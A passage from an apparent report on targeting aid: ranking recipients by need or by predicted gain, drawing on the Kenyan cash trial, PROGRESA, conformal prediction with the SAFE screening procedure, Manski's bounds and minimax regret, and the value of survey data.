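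Weights can't replace missing data, however. A weight multiplies an estimate of need, so if the system wrongly estimates that a district has no poor people, doubling its weight changes nothing. If the estimate is too low but above zero, the right weight would correct it. When the agency filled the gap for district D with the average of the surveyed districts, each hungry person there counted for three-eighths as much as one in district A. A weight of 8/3 would have made them count equally, but calculating it would have required already knowing the true level of need in D.

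An agency can instead add a constraint that reserves part of the budget for districts without a survey. The earlier lottery for spare transfers in districts C and D did this, and it reduced the true exclusion error without any estimate of need in either district. The agency still has to decide how much to reserve, and how much of that to spend on finding out who lives there. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* funds data collection and payments from a single budget in its simulations for Ethiopia, so collecting data on more households leaves less money for payments.

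## Giving to those in greatest need or to those who would gain most

The same grant can help some families more than others. One family may spend it on food and be as poor as before a year later, while another buys a cow and keeps earning from it. Simply adding each payment to what a person already consumes leaves out this difference. When the effects differ, an agency has to decide whether to rank people by how badly off they are or by how much better off aid would make them.

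Let *Y*₀ be a person's living standard without aid and *Y*₁ the same person's living standard with it. The gain is Δ = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. As before, *X* is what the agency can observe and E means "the average of". The agency could put first the people with

- the greatest need: lowest E(*Y*₀ | *X*)
- the greatest gain: highest E(Δ | *X*)
- the greatest weighted gain: highest *W*(*Y*₀ + Δ) − *W*(*Y*₀)

*W* measures how good each living standard is and, like Hanna and Olken's welfare formula, normally gives more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. For small gains, the weighted gain is roughly Δ multiplied by the value of an extra dollar to that person. Suppose a grant would add 30 cents a day for someone living on $1 and 45 cents for someone living on $2. Ranking by need puts the first person ahead, while ranking by gain favours the second. Ranking by weighted gain favours the first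 only if a cent counts more than 1.5 times as much for the poorer person. If everyone gained the same amount, ranking by need and ranking by weighted gain would give the same order.

### The Kenyan cash trial

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the lists differ in practice. The details below come from the 2022 working paper of the same name. GiveDirectly had given about $1,000, three-quarters of a year's household spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in Siaya County, western Kenya. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households from treated and untreated villages, surveyed 9 to 31 months after payments were due to start.

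Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the grant, so the researchers estimated each household's gain from similar households. They compared households on 16 traits typical of a proxy means test, such as household size, livestock and whether the head was a widow. They used a causal forest, a set of many decision trees that split households by these traits into groups where the grant seemed to have had different effects. A household's estimated gain is the difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated households that the trees group with it. A similar forest predicted how well off each household would be without the grant. To avoid fitting noise, the researchers classified each household with models trained on the others, and repeated the procedure 150 times.

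They then marked the half of households predicted to be most deprived and the half predicted to gain most.

| Outcome | Share of the most deprived half also in the half that gains most | Average gain, most deprived half | Average gain, half that gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 26% | $247 | $405 |
| Assets | 26% | $154 | $188 |
| Income | 45% | $79 | $94 |

*Dollars adjusted for local prices. Two halves picked at random would overlap by 50%.*

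An agency that switched from ranking by need to ranking by consumption gain would therefore replace about three-quarters of its recipients. The new recipients would gain more, but they would already be better off. Without the grant, people in the most deprived half consumed 45% less than people in the half that gained most.

Household size was the best predictor of both need and gain. Larger households were better off per person and gained more from the grant, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The most deprived households were more likely to have an elderly member or a widow at their head. Ranking by gain would tend to move money from widows and old people to families with several working-age adults.

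The evidence that households gain different amounts is strong only for consumption. For assets and income, the researchers could not rule out that every household gained the same amount, in which case ranking households by gain would reflect only noise. Even for consumption, the 95% interval for the $159 difference between the groups runs from −$31 to $268.

### How strongly a planner must favour the poor

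To weigh gains against need, the researchers used a formula for *W* with one adjustable number, α. When α is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and as α rises, dollars to the poor count for more. The same formula describes attitudes to risk, which helps in interpreting values of α. A person with an α of 0.001, about the average in a Nairobi laboratory study, would swap an even chance of $100 or nothing for a certain $49. A person with an α of 0.012 would accept $36.

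If the planner had to choose between the most deprived half of households and the half that gained most, helping those that gained most was better until α reached 0.010 to 0.012, depending on the outcome. A planner with an α of 0.015 who could pick any half of the households would still take 41% to 64% of recipients from outside the most deprived half. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting deprivation alone makes sense only for a planner whose preferences are "extremely redistributive".

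A rough check with the group averages suggests a lower threshold. Consumption rose 1.64 times as much in the half that gained most as in the most deprived half (405 ÷ 247), so helping the most deprived is better if a dollar counts at least 1.64 times as much for them. A common rule values a dollar in inverse proportion to consumption. The most deprived consumed $503 per person and the others $911, so under this rule a dollar counts 1.81 times as much for the most deprived, which is above the threshold. The welfare formula that Hanna and Olken used for Indonesia and Peru gives an even higher ratio of 5.9.

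This check leaves out the variation within each half. Haushofer and colleagues accounted for that variation household by household, and they report similar results with another standard formula. The check doesn't overturn their finding that the two lists differ, but an agency shouldn't assume from this one study that only an extreme egalitarian would put the poorest first.

The setting matters too, because Siaya was peaceful and had a growing economy, which gave people with a business idea customers. Inequality within villages was low, and every household in the analysis had already been classed as poor because it had a thatched roof. The surveys cover less than three years, and a single large grant may reward investment more than a monthly ration would. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

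### Which gain to count

Who gains most also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people had skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the half that gained most. On total food consumption, the half that gained most gained about twice as much as the most deprived half. The researchers trust total consumption more because the index works like a per-person measure, so it understates what a fixed grant does for a large family.

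The households that gain most are different again when the gain is measured in child survival. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected records of more than 100,000 births in the area of the same trial. The grants led to 48% fewer deaths before age one and 45% fewer before age five. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%, and women worked 53% less around the time of birth. The fall in deaths was concentrated in households whose consumption rose little, and Walker and colleagues suggest that families were trading off financial investment against health. A model trained to find the largest consumption gains would give low scores to many of the households where the grants saved children's lives.

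Timing also mattered, because the effect faded quickly if the cash arrived more than three months from the birth. An agency trying to save infants would look for women about to give birth, and it could not identify them from a poverty score or a forecast of consumption gains.

### Places without a trial

A survey can measure need in a district, but measuring gains takes a trial or another credible comparison between people who received aid and similar people who didn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that gains are much harder to estimate than the outcome without help. In the Kenyan data, for example, when Haushofer and colleagues replaced the causal forest with ordinary regression, the model predicted an average consumption gain of $816 for the households it recommended, but the actual average was $354.

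*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using different data. Ranking people by gain did better than ranking them by risk unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people. But this result relied on simulated estimates of gains that may be more accurate than real data allow.

Researchers rarely run trials where there is fighting. The Afghan study of digital payments is an exception, but it took place in cities. For most districts like D in the four-district example, an agency has to use an estimate of the gain from a calmer place, and experts disagree about whether to adjust it up or down. The Kenyan grants also raised spending among households that received nothing, because recipients bought from their neighbours. GiveDirectly reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies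 that result by 0.8 for Kenya and by 0.70 to 0.75 for Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda, because it expects smaller effects in poorer and more remote places. Researchers from the original trial predict larger effects in remote places.

Marking down uncertain gains as a precaution has the same effect on a ranking as giving less weight to people in places nobody has studied.

A review by BenYishay and colleagues found little evidence that development projects have worse results in needier areas. Some health programmes do better in these areas. For example, iron supplements and deworming help most when people start with very low haemoglobin. The only study they found with larger effects in less needy places was about European regional funds.

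### The cost of delivery

Remote and insecure places also cost more to serve, which is one reason counting people reached per dollar steers aid away from them. Published costs are mostly for places that are easier to serve. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that about 85% of the programme's spending reaches recipients, with a likely range of 80% to 90%. Delivering $100 therefore costs about another $18, or between $11 and $25. The 6.7 cents per dollar in the Afghan trial was for cities, and WFP's 17 cents is a global average, so some districts could be very expensive.

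Costs already influence where cash aid goes. According to GiveWell, GiveDirectly picks regions mainly by local poverty, but it also considers phone coverage and its own efficiency targets. GiveDirectly deducts the price of any phone it supplies from the grant, so the household pays part of the cost of being reached.

Suppose an agency has $2.4 million for $100 transfers in districts B and D, and its staff can tell who is in need. Delivering a transfer costs $20 in B and $100 in D, where trucks need escorts and agents must carry cash. People in need live on $1.50 a day in B and $0.75 in D. The weighted score counts a dollar twice as much for someone who consumes half as much.

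| What the agency maximises | Score per $1,000 in B | Score per $1,000 in D |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Weighted gain | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Weighted gain, with D's gain halved for lack of evidence | 8.3 | 5.0 |

*Invented figures. Before any markdown, a transfer adds the same amount to consumption in both districts.*

An agency that counts people reached would spend everything in B and help 20,000 people. D would get nothing until the budget passed the $4.8 million needed to pay everyone in need in B. An agency that uses the weighted score would spend the money in D instead and reach 12,000 people. But D's lead is small, and B would score higher if the agency discounted D's gain by more than 17% or if delivery in D cost more than $140 a transfer.

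In real programmes too, the extra weight given to poorer recipients can matter more than costs. GiveWell rates the same grants as more valuable per dollar in Malawi than in Kenya, mainly because it thinks recipients in Malawi are poorer and so benefit more.

Leaving cost out of the written objective would not protect D, because software that maximises a total score within a fixed budget still has to compare each person's score with the cost of reaching them. To serve D, the agency has to give people there enough extra weight, reserve money for the district, or work down the list in order of need and accept reaching 8,000 fewer people.

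### The arguments for need and for benefit

Impartiality gives priority to the most urgent need, and the best argument for keeping to it is that deprivation often limits how much people gain from aid. A widow may do less with a grant because nobody will lend to her, or because she has no other adult to mind a stall. Ranking by gain would then refuse her aid for the same reason that she is poor. Haushofer and colleagues warn of this themselves, since several marginalised groups in their data gained less from the cash. Keeping someone alive this month is also no less important because she will still be poor next year. A practical argument is that a rejected family can dispute what an official has recorded about its roof or its meals, but it cannot disprove a forecast of what it would have done with the money.

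The case for giving to those who would gain most is that aid is meant to make people's lives better. Training someone to run a business achieves nothing if they are unable to run one, however poor they are, and it takes a place that could have changed someone else's life. Ranking by weighted gain still favours the poor, because it counts each dollar they gain for more. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that people who didn't yet know which household they would belong to might agree to such a rule. On this view, an agency should still help people who gain little from cash, but with something that works better for them, such as regular support over a longer period.

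The two sides disagree most about large grants meant to raise future earnings. They disagree much less about emergency food or treatment for malnutrition, where the aid supplies what the person lacks and the worst-off often gain most. For such relief, ranking by need requires far less data and probably loses little benefit. Ranking by need is harder to defend for a $1,000 grant, but the Kenyan evidence is too uncertain, and too dependent on the outcome chosen, to justify ranking by predicted gain alone.

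### Inferring values from a programme's choices

Agencies seldom publish how much weight they give to different people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to work it out from whom a programme puts first. They treat each household's place in the ranking as the result of

priority = weight on the household × (value of its gains + a fixed value of receiving aid)

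Researchers can infer a programme's priorities by using a trial to estimate how much each household would gain from aid, then finding the weights that best explain how the programme ranks households. If the programme ranks two groups equally but one would gain twice as much, it is acting as though a given gain mattered less for that group.

They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican cash programme launched in 1997 that phased in payments at random across 506 villages. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, but the programme also raised their consumption by much more. Although the ranking appears to favour indigenous households, after allowing for these larger gains it implied a weight on them about a sixth lower than on other households. With equal weights, they would have ranked even higher.

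The researchers then asked 429 Mexican residents in 2023 whom such a programme should favour. Respondents wanted slightly more weight on indigenous households, so the original score conflicted with their stated values. A revised score from 2003 came close to their answer on this point and put less weight on low incomes than the original had. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without the government's permission.

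The implied values depend on the strong assumption that certain traits, such as the number of young women in a household, affect how much it gains but not how much weight the programme gives it. They also depend on how the analyst scores gains. When Björkegren and colleagues counted consumption in pesos instead of proportionally, the implied weight on indigenous households turned positive. A programme's designers may also have been wrong about who would gain, in which case the weights reflect that mistake rather than a preference.

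The method also assumes that every household costs the same to treat, which was nearly true in Mexico but isn't in districts B and D, where an analyst would have to divide each weighted gain by the cost. An agency that serves B first at $120 a transfer, when it could serve D at $200, is acting as though a transfer in D were worth at most 1.67 times as much as one in B (200 ÷ 120). If the agency has stated in its strategy that a dollar counts double for people as poor as those in D, either it isn't following that strategy or it believes that aid achieves less there. Donors can ask which explanation is correct and what evidence supports it.

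BenYishay and colleagues found that World Bank projects didn't shift towards needier areas as budgets shrank. The Bank's stated goals were to end extreme poverty and raise the living standards of the poorest 40% in every country. The researchers argue that if the Bank was pursuing other aims instead, the benefits would have had to be very large to make up for the difference in need.

Such an audit is weakest where it is most needed. If nobody has measured what aid achieves in district D, an analyst can't tell whether the agency gives people there a low weight or expects them to gain little. Managers who leave D off the list can say aid would have done no good there, and nobody will have the data to contradict them.

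## Deciding under uncertainty, and when to pay for a survey

Suppose surveyors find that people in one village live on $2.30 a day. A model predicts the same figure for an unsurveyed village, but people there are equally likely to live on $1.30 or $3.30. If the poverty line is $2.15, a system that uses only the best guess gives neither village anything. But the expected poverty gap is zero in the surveyed village and $0.425 a person per day in the unsurveyed one (half of the $0.85 gap at $1.30), so the unsurveyed village has the stronger claim to aid.

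Under the gap-minimising rule, the next cent goes where people are most likely to be poor, which may not be where the expected gap is largest. The unsurveyed village, where people have a 50% chance of being poor, would therefore come after a village where surveyors have found people living on $1.80, even though the gap there is only $0.35.

The agency could also pay to survey the village before deciding. Suppose the village has 300 people and the programme lasts 90 days. Covering the possible shortfall of $0.85 per person per day costs $22,950 (0.85 × 300 × 90), and there is a 50% chance that nobody needs the money. If the agency surveys the village first and pays only if people turn out to be poor, its expected payments fall by $11,475. A survey that costs less than this reduction saves money on average, as long as it doesn't delay the aid for long.

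These calculations need an estimate of how wrong a prediction might be. Most poverty maps don't come with one that an agency can trust.

### How conformal prediction works

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time, such as 90%. A model can produce a 90% interval through quantile regression, by predicting the levels that 5% and 95% of similar places fall below. But these intervals are often too narrow. Pettersson and colleagues trained a satellite model this way, and its 90% intervals contained the true wealth of only 79.5% of the neighbourhoods kept out of training.

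Conformal prediction corrects such intervals with a small amount of extra survey data. The steps, as explained by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, are:

1. Keep back some surveyed villages, called the calibration set, that the model has never seen.
2. For each one, record how far the true value lies outside the model's interval, using a negative number if it lies inside.
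3. Sort these *n* misses from smallest to largest and find the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. Widen every new interval by that amount at both ends.

With 99 calibration villages, the position is 90. If the 90th miss is 4 points, an interval of 20 to 40 widens to 16 to 44.

This works because, if a new village comes from the same population as the 99, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the widened interval contains the true value. This holds for any model, so a bad model produces very wide intervals instead of misleading ones.

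After this correction, the intervals of Pettersson and colleagues covered 90.0% of neighbourhoods, but they were very wide. The median interval spanned 28.7 points on the 100-point wealth index, even though the model's *R*² was 0.75. Centred on the average score, an interval of that width runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and includes about 40% of all the surveyed neighbourhoods. Households at the bottom of this range have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the top have televisions and refrigerators.

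Improving the model would narrow the intervals only slowly. An interval's width is roughly proportional to the typical error, and so to the square root of 1 − *R*². Halving the width would require cutting 1 − *R*² to a quarter of its present value, by raising *R*² from 0.75 to about 0.94.

### Classifying only the clear cases

An agency often needs to know only whether a neighbourhood is below a cut-off, and an interval gives it a natural rule. The neighbourhood counts as poor if the whole interval lies below the cut-off, and as not poor if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval crosses the cut-off, the system makes no decision.

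Standard intervals are wider than this decision requires because they also cover errors that don't affect it. Predicting 50 for a neighbourhood that scores 70 is a large miss, but it puts the neighbourhood on the correct side of a line at 20. Pettersson and colleagues therefore calibrate the two ends of the interval separately, in a method they call conformalized thresholding. They set the lower end using only calibration neighbourhoods truly below the line, since only these can be wrongly turned away, and the upper end using those truly above it. They tested the method with a line at 20 points and a limit of 5% on each kind of error.

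| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classed as above the line | Better-off neighbourhoods classed as below it | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The new method makes exactly as many errors as its 5% limits allow, so it classifies twice as many neighbourhoods as the standard intervals do. The limits apply to all poor neighbourhoods and all better-off ones, including those left undecided, so the error rate among classified neighbourhoods is higher, at about 7% (5.0 ÷ 69.3). The remaining 30.7% of neighbourhoods still need a decision.

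### SAFE

Pettersson and colleagues build on this method in SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), a procedure they propose for aid programmes. It sorts neighbourhoods into those that get aid directly, those that get none and those that surveyors must visit before the programme decides.

1. Managers set an exclusion cap, the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods they are willing to leave without aid.
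2. The system withholds aid from neighbourhoods that are confidently above the line, using the calibration survey to keep wrongful exclusions within the cap.
3. For the remaining neighbourhoods, it tries different levels of confidence for giving aid without a survey. At one extreme it pays them all, and at the other it surveys them all.
4. It estimates the result of each level from the calibration survey and picks the one that gives the most aid per recipient, (budget − cost of surveys) ÷ number of neighbourhoods aided.
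5. Surveyors visit the uncertain neighbourhoods, and the agency pays those that turn out to be eligible.

Suppose a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, 250 of them eligible, and a budget of $100,000. A survey costs $100 per neighbourhood. With a 5% cap, the system screens out 500 neighbourhoods and leaves 500, of which 238 are eligible. Paying all 500 gives them $200 each. Surveying all 500 costs half the budget and leaves $210 for each of the 238. If the system pays the 200 clearest cases directly and surveys the other 300, of which 80 prove eligible, it spends $30,000 on surveys and can give 280 neighbourhoods $250 each. About 42 of those 280 are not eligible, but finding them would cost more than it saved.

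Pettersson and colleagues simulated SAFE in 17 countries with surveys completed after 2020. For each country, they used a satellite model trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were eligible. At every exclusion cap from zero to 30%, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than the other feasible strategies, and with looser caps it came close to what perfect information would allow.

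Part of that advantage comes from the assumed costs. The simulated budget was exactly enough to survey every neighbourhood, so an agency that did so would have no money left for aid. The next table shows the results of the simple strategies with this budget and with one ten times as large.

| Strategy, with a 5% cap | Budget of 100 per neighbourhood | Budget of 1,000 per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
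| Pay everyone | 105 | 1,053 |
| Survey everyone, then pay the eligible | 21 | 3,811 |
| Perfect information | 421 | 4,211 |

*Aid per eligible recipient, calculated from the simulation's cost assumptions. A survey costs 100, and each strategy leaves out 5% of eligible neighbourhoods.*

With the larger budget, surveying everyone already achieves 90% of what is possible, so no other procedure could add much. SAFE is most useful when surveys are expensive compared with the aid.

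Managers have to set the cap themselves, because software choosing it to maximise the score in step 4 would choose a loose one. Leaving people out raises aid per recipient, since fewer recipients share the budget. If an agency that pays everyone drops 30% of neighbourhoods at random, its score rises from 100 to 143, even though eligible neighbourhoods still receive a quarter of the money.

SAFE also treats all eligible neighbourhoods alike, so excluding one just below the line counts as much towards the cap as excluding the poorest in the country. Pettersson and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a measure of how severe poverty is. Surveyors would then go where a mistake would do the most harm.

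### Limits of the guarantee

The cap is an average over the whole population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of people. Intervals that are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one still meet a 90% coverage guarantee. Similarly, if a country has 1,000 eligible neighbourhoods and 40 are in one remote region, SAFE could exclude all 40 and stay within a 5% cap. No method can guarantee the stated coverage for every kind of place without further assumptions.

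Such errors are likely to be concentrated in cities. When Pettersson and colleagues mapped SAFE's decisions with a 5% cap, SAFE mostly gave aid directly to poorer rural areas and withheld it from dense urban centres. It often assigned surveys to smaller cities and the edges of large ones. Satellite models sometimes miss poor people in built-up areas, so urban slums could make up much of the 5%.

The ranking argument also requires the calibration villages to resemble the places where the agency uses the model. Suppose the model's errors are equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10 points in accessible villages, and from 0 to 30 points in remote ones. If surveyors reached only accessible villages, the correction would be 9 points, which covers 90% of accessible villages but only 30% of remote ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same problem, in which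 over-representing a group with small errors in the calibration data makes the intervals too narrow for everyone else.

If surveyors did reach some remote villages, analysts can give those more weight. The method, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives each calibration village the weight

*w*(*X*) = share of villages like it where the model will be used ÷ share of villages like it in the calibration set

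If remote villages are 5% of the calibration set and 50% of the places the agency wants to serve, each remote village gets a weight of 10. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), villages that look alike must have the same spread of true values in both sets, and the calibration set must include every kind of village the agency wants to serve. Its guarantee is exact only if the weights are known.

A district at war can fail all three conditions. Fighting may have closed the markets without damaging the roofs, so villages look the same from above as peaceful ones but are much poorer. If no surveyor has visited any village under siege, the denominator of the weight is zero. Without a recent census, analysts can only guess the numerator.

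Pettersson and colleagues found clear geographical patterns in the width of the model's intervals, but no clear link with wealth. Most of relatively wealthy North Africa has wide intervals, for example, while Egypt does not. An agency therefore can't use a wide interval as a sign of need, and a rule that sent surveyors wherever the intervals were widest would send many of them to North Africa.

A narrow interval in a war zone isn't reassuring either. Pettersson and colleagues say they have not established how often the intervals on their continental map contain the true value, because the map's 2021 grid squares differ from the older survey clusters used for calibration. They recommend paying for a small, recent calibration survey in each region where an agency uses the model, and repeating it as conditions change.

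### Separate caps for poorly covered groups

An agency can keep errors from concentrating in one region by capping them in each region. Analysts then calibrate each group using only its own villages, a method Angelopoulos and Bates call group-balanced conformal prediction. If the model is inaccurate for remote villages, the correction there will be large, so few of them will be screened out and more money will go to surveying or paying them. Pettersson and colleagues leave this extension of SAFE to future work.

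However, each group needs its own data. For a 5% cap, the correction is the miss at position (*n* + 1) × 0.95 among the group's eligible calibration neighbourhoods. That position exists only if *n* is at least 19. If a quarter of the group's neighbourhoods are eligible, surveyors have to visit about 76 to find 19. At 20 to 30 households per neighbourhood, that means 1,500 to 2,300 interviews. In a district where 80% of neighbourhoods are eligible, they need only about 24 visits and 500 to 700 interviews. A separate cap is therefore cheapest where need is most widespread, provided that surveyors can get in.

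Nineteen is a bare minimum, because the cap holds only on average across possible calibration samples. With 19 eligible neighbourhoods, the true exclusion rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 199, the chance that it exceeds 10% is below 1%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage often falls well short of the target when samples are small, and proposes a modified guarantee for such cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which usually keeps a 90% interval's true coverage between 88% and 92%.

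If a group has fewer than 19 eligible neighbourhoods in the data, the method cannot validly screen anyone out at a 5% cap. The agency then has to survey the group's neighbourhoods or pay them. This is a good default because it never excludes anyone for lack of data.

### Bounds for districts C and D

Some districts have no local survey, such as C and D in the four-district example. The economist Charles Manski, who has spent decades studying what can be concluded from incomplete data, recommends starting with no assumption about the missing values and reporting the range of answers that remain possible (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026).

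Half of the people in the example live in surveyed districts, where 30% are in need on average. If *u* is the unknown share in C and D, the overall share in need is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × *u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall share lies between 15% and 65%, or between 60,000 and 260,000 people. The range is 50 percentage points wide because there is no data for half the people. Interviewing more people in A and B wouldn't narrow it.

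This range is too wide to be much use for planning, but a modest assumption can narrow it. Suppose the agency is confident that C and D, where fighting keeps surveyors out, are at least as badly off as B. The number in need is then between 140,000 and 260,000. That range includes the true figure of 200,000, but not the 120,000 produced by filling in C and D with the average of A and B. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and filling in the average assumes that data are missing at random, which is a very strong assumption in a war zone.

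### Minimising the largest regret

The agency still has to choose. Suppose it has 40,000 transfers to give out by lottery in C and D. Based on what traders and displaced people report, it estimates that 40% to 80% of people in C are in need, and 30% to 100% in D. It has no good basis for saying which values within these ranges are more likely.

Manski discusses three ways to decide:

- Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. At worst, 40% of transfers in C reach someone in need, compared with 30% in D, so all the transfers go to C.
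- Maximising the expected result requires probabilities. If every value in each range is equally likely, the averages are 60% in C and 65% in D, so all the transfers go to D.
- Minimax regret looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which this largest possible loss is smallest.

If *L* and *U* are the lower and upper bounds for each district, the minimax-regret share for D is

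(*U*_D − *L*_C) ÷ [(*U*_D − *L*_C) + (*U*_C − *L*_D)] = (100 − 40) ÷ [(100 − 40) + (80 − 30)] = 55%

| Rule | Transfers in C | Transfers in D | Largest possible regret | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 40,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Highest expected result | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Minimax regret | 18,200 | 21,800 | 10,900 | 28,400 |

*Regret is measured in people in need missed. The last column uses the true shares of 60% and 80%, which the agency doesn't know.*

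Splitting the transfers roughly halves the largest possible mistake. Sending everything to D turned out better here, but would have been a bad choice if need in D had been 30%. Maximin is the worst rule for poorly measured places, because it relies on each district's lower bound, and the less an agency knows about a district, the lower that bound is. Manski thinks the three rules can be called reasonable, but not optimal.

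Minimax regret suits the humanitarian goal: an agency that used it to divide transfers between districts could never drop a district merely because nobody had measured it. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that, when data are missing, the rule gives everything to one option only if that option is better whatever the missing values are, and otherwise splits the allocation between options.

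Minimax regret can still fail unsurveyed people if the agency counts only transfers that reach someone in need. In A and B, the survey identifies everyone in need, so a transfer there always reaches one of them, and no lottery in C or D can do better. The rule would then send nothing to C and D until everyone in need in A and B had been paid.

### Reserving a share of the aid

To give people in C and D an equal claim, the agency can reserve part of the budget for them and use the bounds to decide how much. If C and D are each at least as badly off as B, they contain at least 80,000 of 140,000 people in need, or 57%. If everyone in C and D is in need, they contain 200,000 of 260,000, or 77%. Under the first assumption, the agency therefore needs to reserve at least 57% to treat people equally, though the true share is 70%.

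The reserve reaches fewer people in need overall. Of 100,000 transfers, about 57,100 go to C and D, where a lottery divided equally between the two districts reaches 40,000 people in need. The other 42,900 all reach people in need in A and B, for a total of 82,900. Paying everyone in need in A and B first, then holding a lottery in C and D with the remaining transfers, reached 88,000. The reserve thus reaches 12,000 more people in need in the unsurveyed districts and 17,000 fewer in the surveyed ones. I don't expect every agency to accept that trade, but one that claims to act on need alone can't justify the alternative by pointing out that people in A and B were easier to find.

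Registering people in C and D would recover much of the loss. About 30% of the lottery's transfers go to people who aren't in need, so the agency could spend up to 30% of the reserve on finding out who is and still reach as many people in need. The limit is 40% in C, where 60% of people are in need, and 20% in D, where 80% are. Surveying a sample of a few hundred households would be enough to show whether a district is more like C or D.

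### Surveys or more aid

Money spent on data could have gone to recipients. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare two ways of finding more of the people in greatest need, which are to improve the predictions or to keep the same predictions and include more people. They define

prediction-access ratio = gain from including more people ÷ gain from better predictions

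The agency should include more people if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is less than this ratio.

In the 1,000-household example, a programme that uses a formula with an *R*² of 0.5 to choose 200 households to pay reaches 114 of the 200 poor ones. Paying ten more households, 1% of the population, would reach about 3.6 more poor ones. Raising *R*² by one point, to 0.51, would reach about 1.1 more. The ratio of these gains is about 3.5, so improving prediction is better value than paying more households only if a point of *R*² costs less than about three payments.

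The strength of this case against surveys depends on the size of the programme. In a country of a million households, the three payments become about 2,900. At $100 each, a point of *R*² is worth $290,000. The cost of a sample survey grows much more slowly than the population, so large programmes have more reason to invest in data.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, under a wide range of conditions, a small increase in the share of people a programme can include helps at least as much as an equally small improvement in prediction. This holds, for example, when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in that group. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it has the largest effects when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.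 The proof assumes that outcomes and errors are normally distributed.

They also tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The researchers' model had an *R*² of only 0.15. To find 75% of the people at high risk, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share who are at high risk. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper did almost as well as the complex model, finding between 1% and 8% fewer high-risk people.

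For humanitarian agencies, this suggests spending less on refining models for places that already have surveys and more on first surveys for places that have none. Without local data, a model may explain almost nothing about who is poor in district D, and the first improvement matters most there. Even then, an agency needs some aid to hand out. In the German data, when selection was no better than random, it was usually best to secure enough capacity to help the first 5% to 10% of people before investing in prediction.

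Sahoo and colleagues estimate what survey data are worth in cash programmes. In September 2026 they extended their study of ending extreme poverty from 23 countries to 34, and now put the cost at $211 billion a year. Training the system on 10% less survey data raised the cost by 1%, or about $2 billion a year, which is more than eight times the value of the entire cancelled US contract for the DHS surveys. Because returns diminish, adding data would probably save less than losing the same amount would cost, but surveys are so cheap compared with transfers that more of them could still pay for themselves many times over. The same study found that replacing household survey data with satellite images in Togo raised costs by 18%, much less than the 43% in the researchers' earlier slides.

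### Where to send survey teams

SAFE's follow-up surveys determine whether a particular neighbourhood is eligible, so they should go where the model's predictions are uncertain. Surveys used to train or calibrate a model have to represent the places where the agency will use it. If an agency added SAFE's follow-up surveys to its next calibration set as if they were a random sample, it would break the assumption behind the cap, because SAFE picks the neighbourhoods that are hardest to classify.

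Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, tested whether it helps to collect training data where the model is weakest. Using phone records and a 2018 survey of 4,595 households in Togo, they simulated adding interviews in rounds, choosing households whose predictions were most uncertain or regions where the model did worst. None of these strategies clearly beat choosing households at random, either on accuracy or on fairness between regions. One improved precision by about 1% but missed more poor people.

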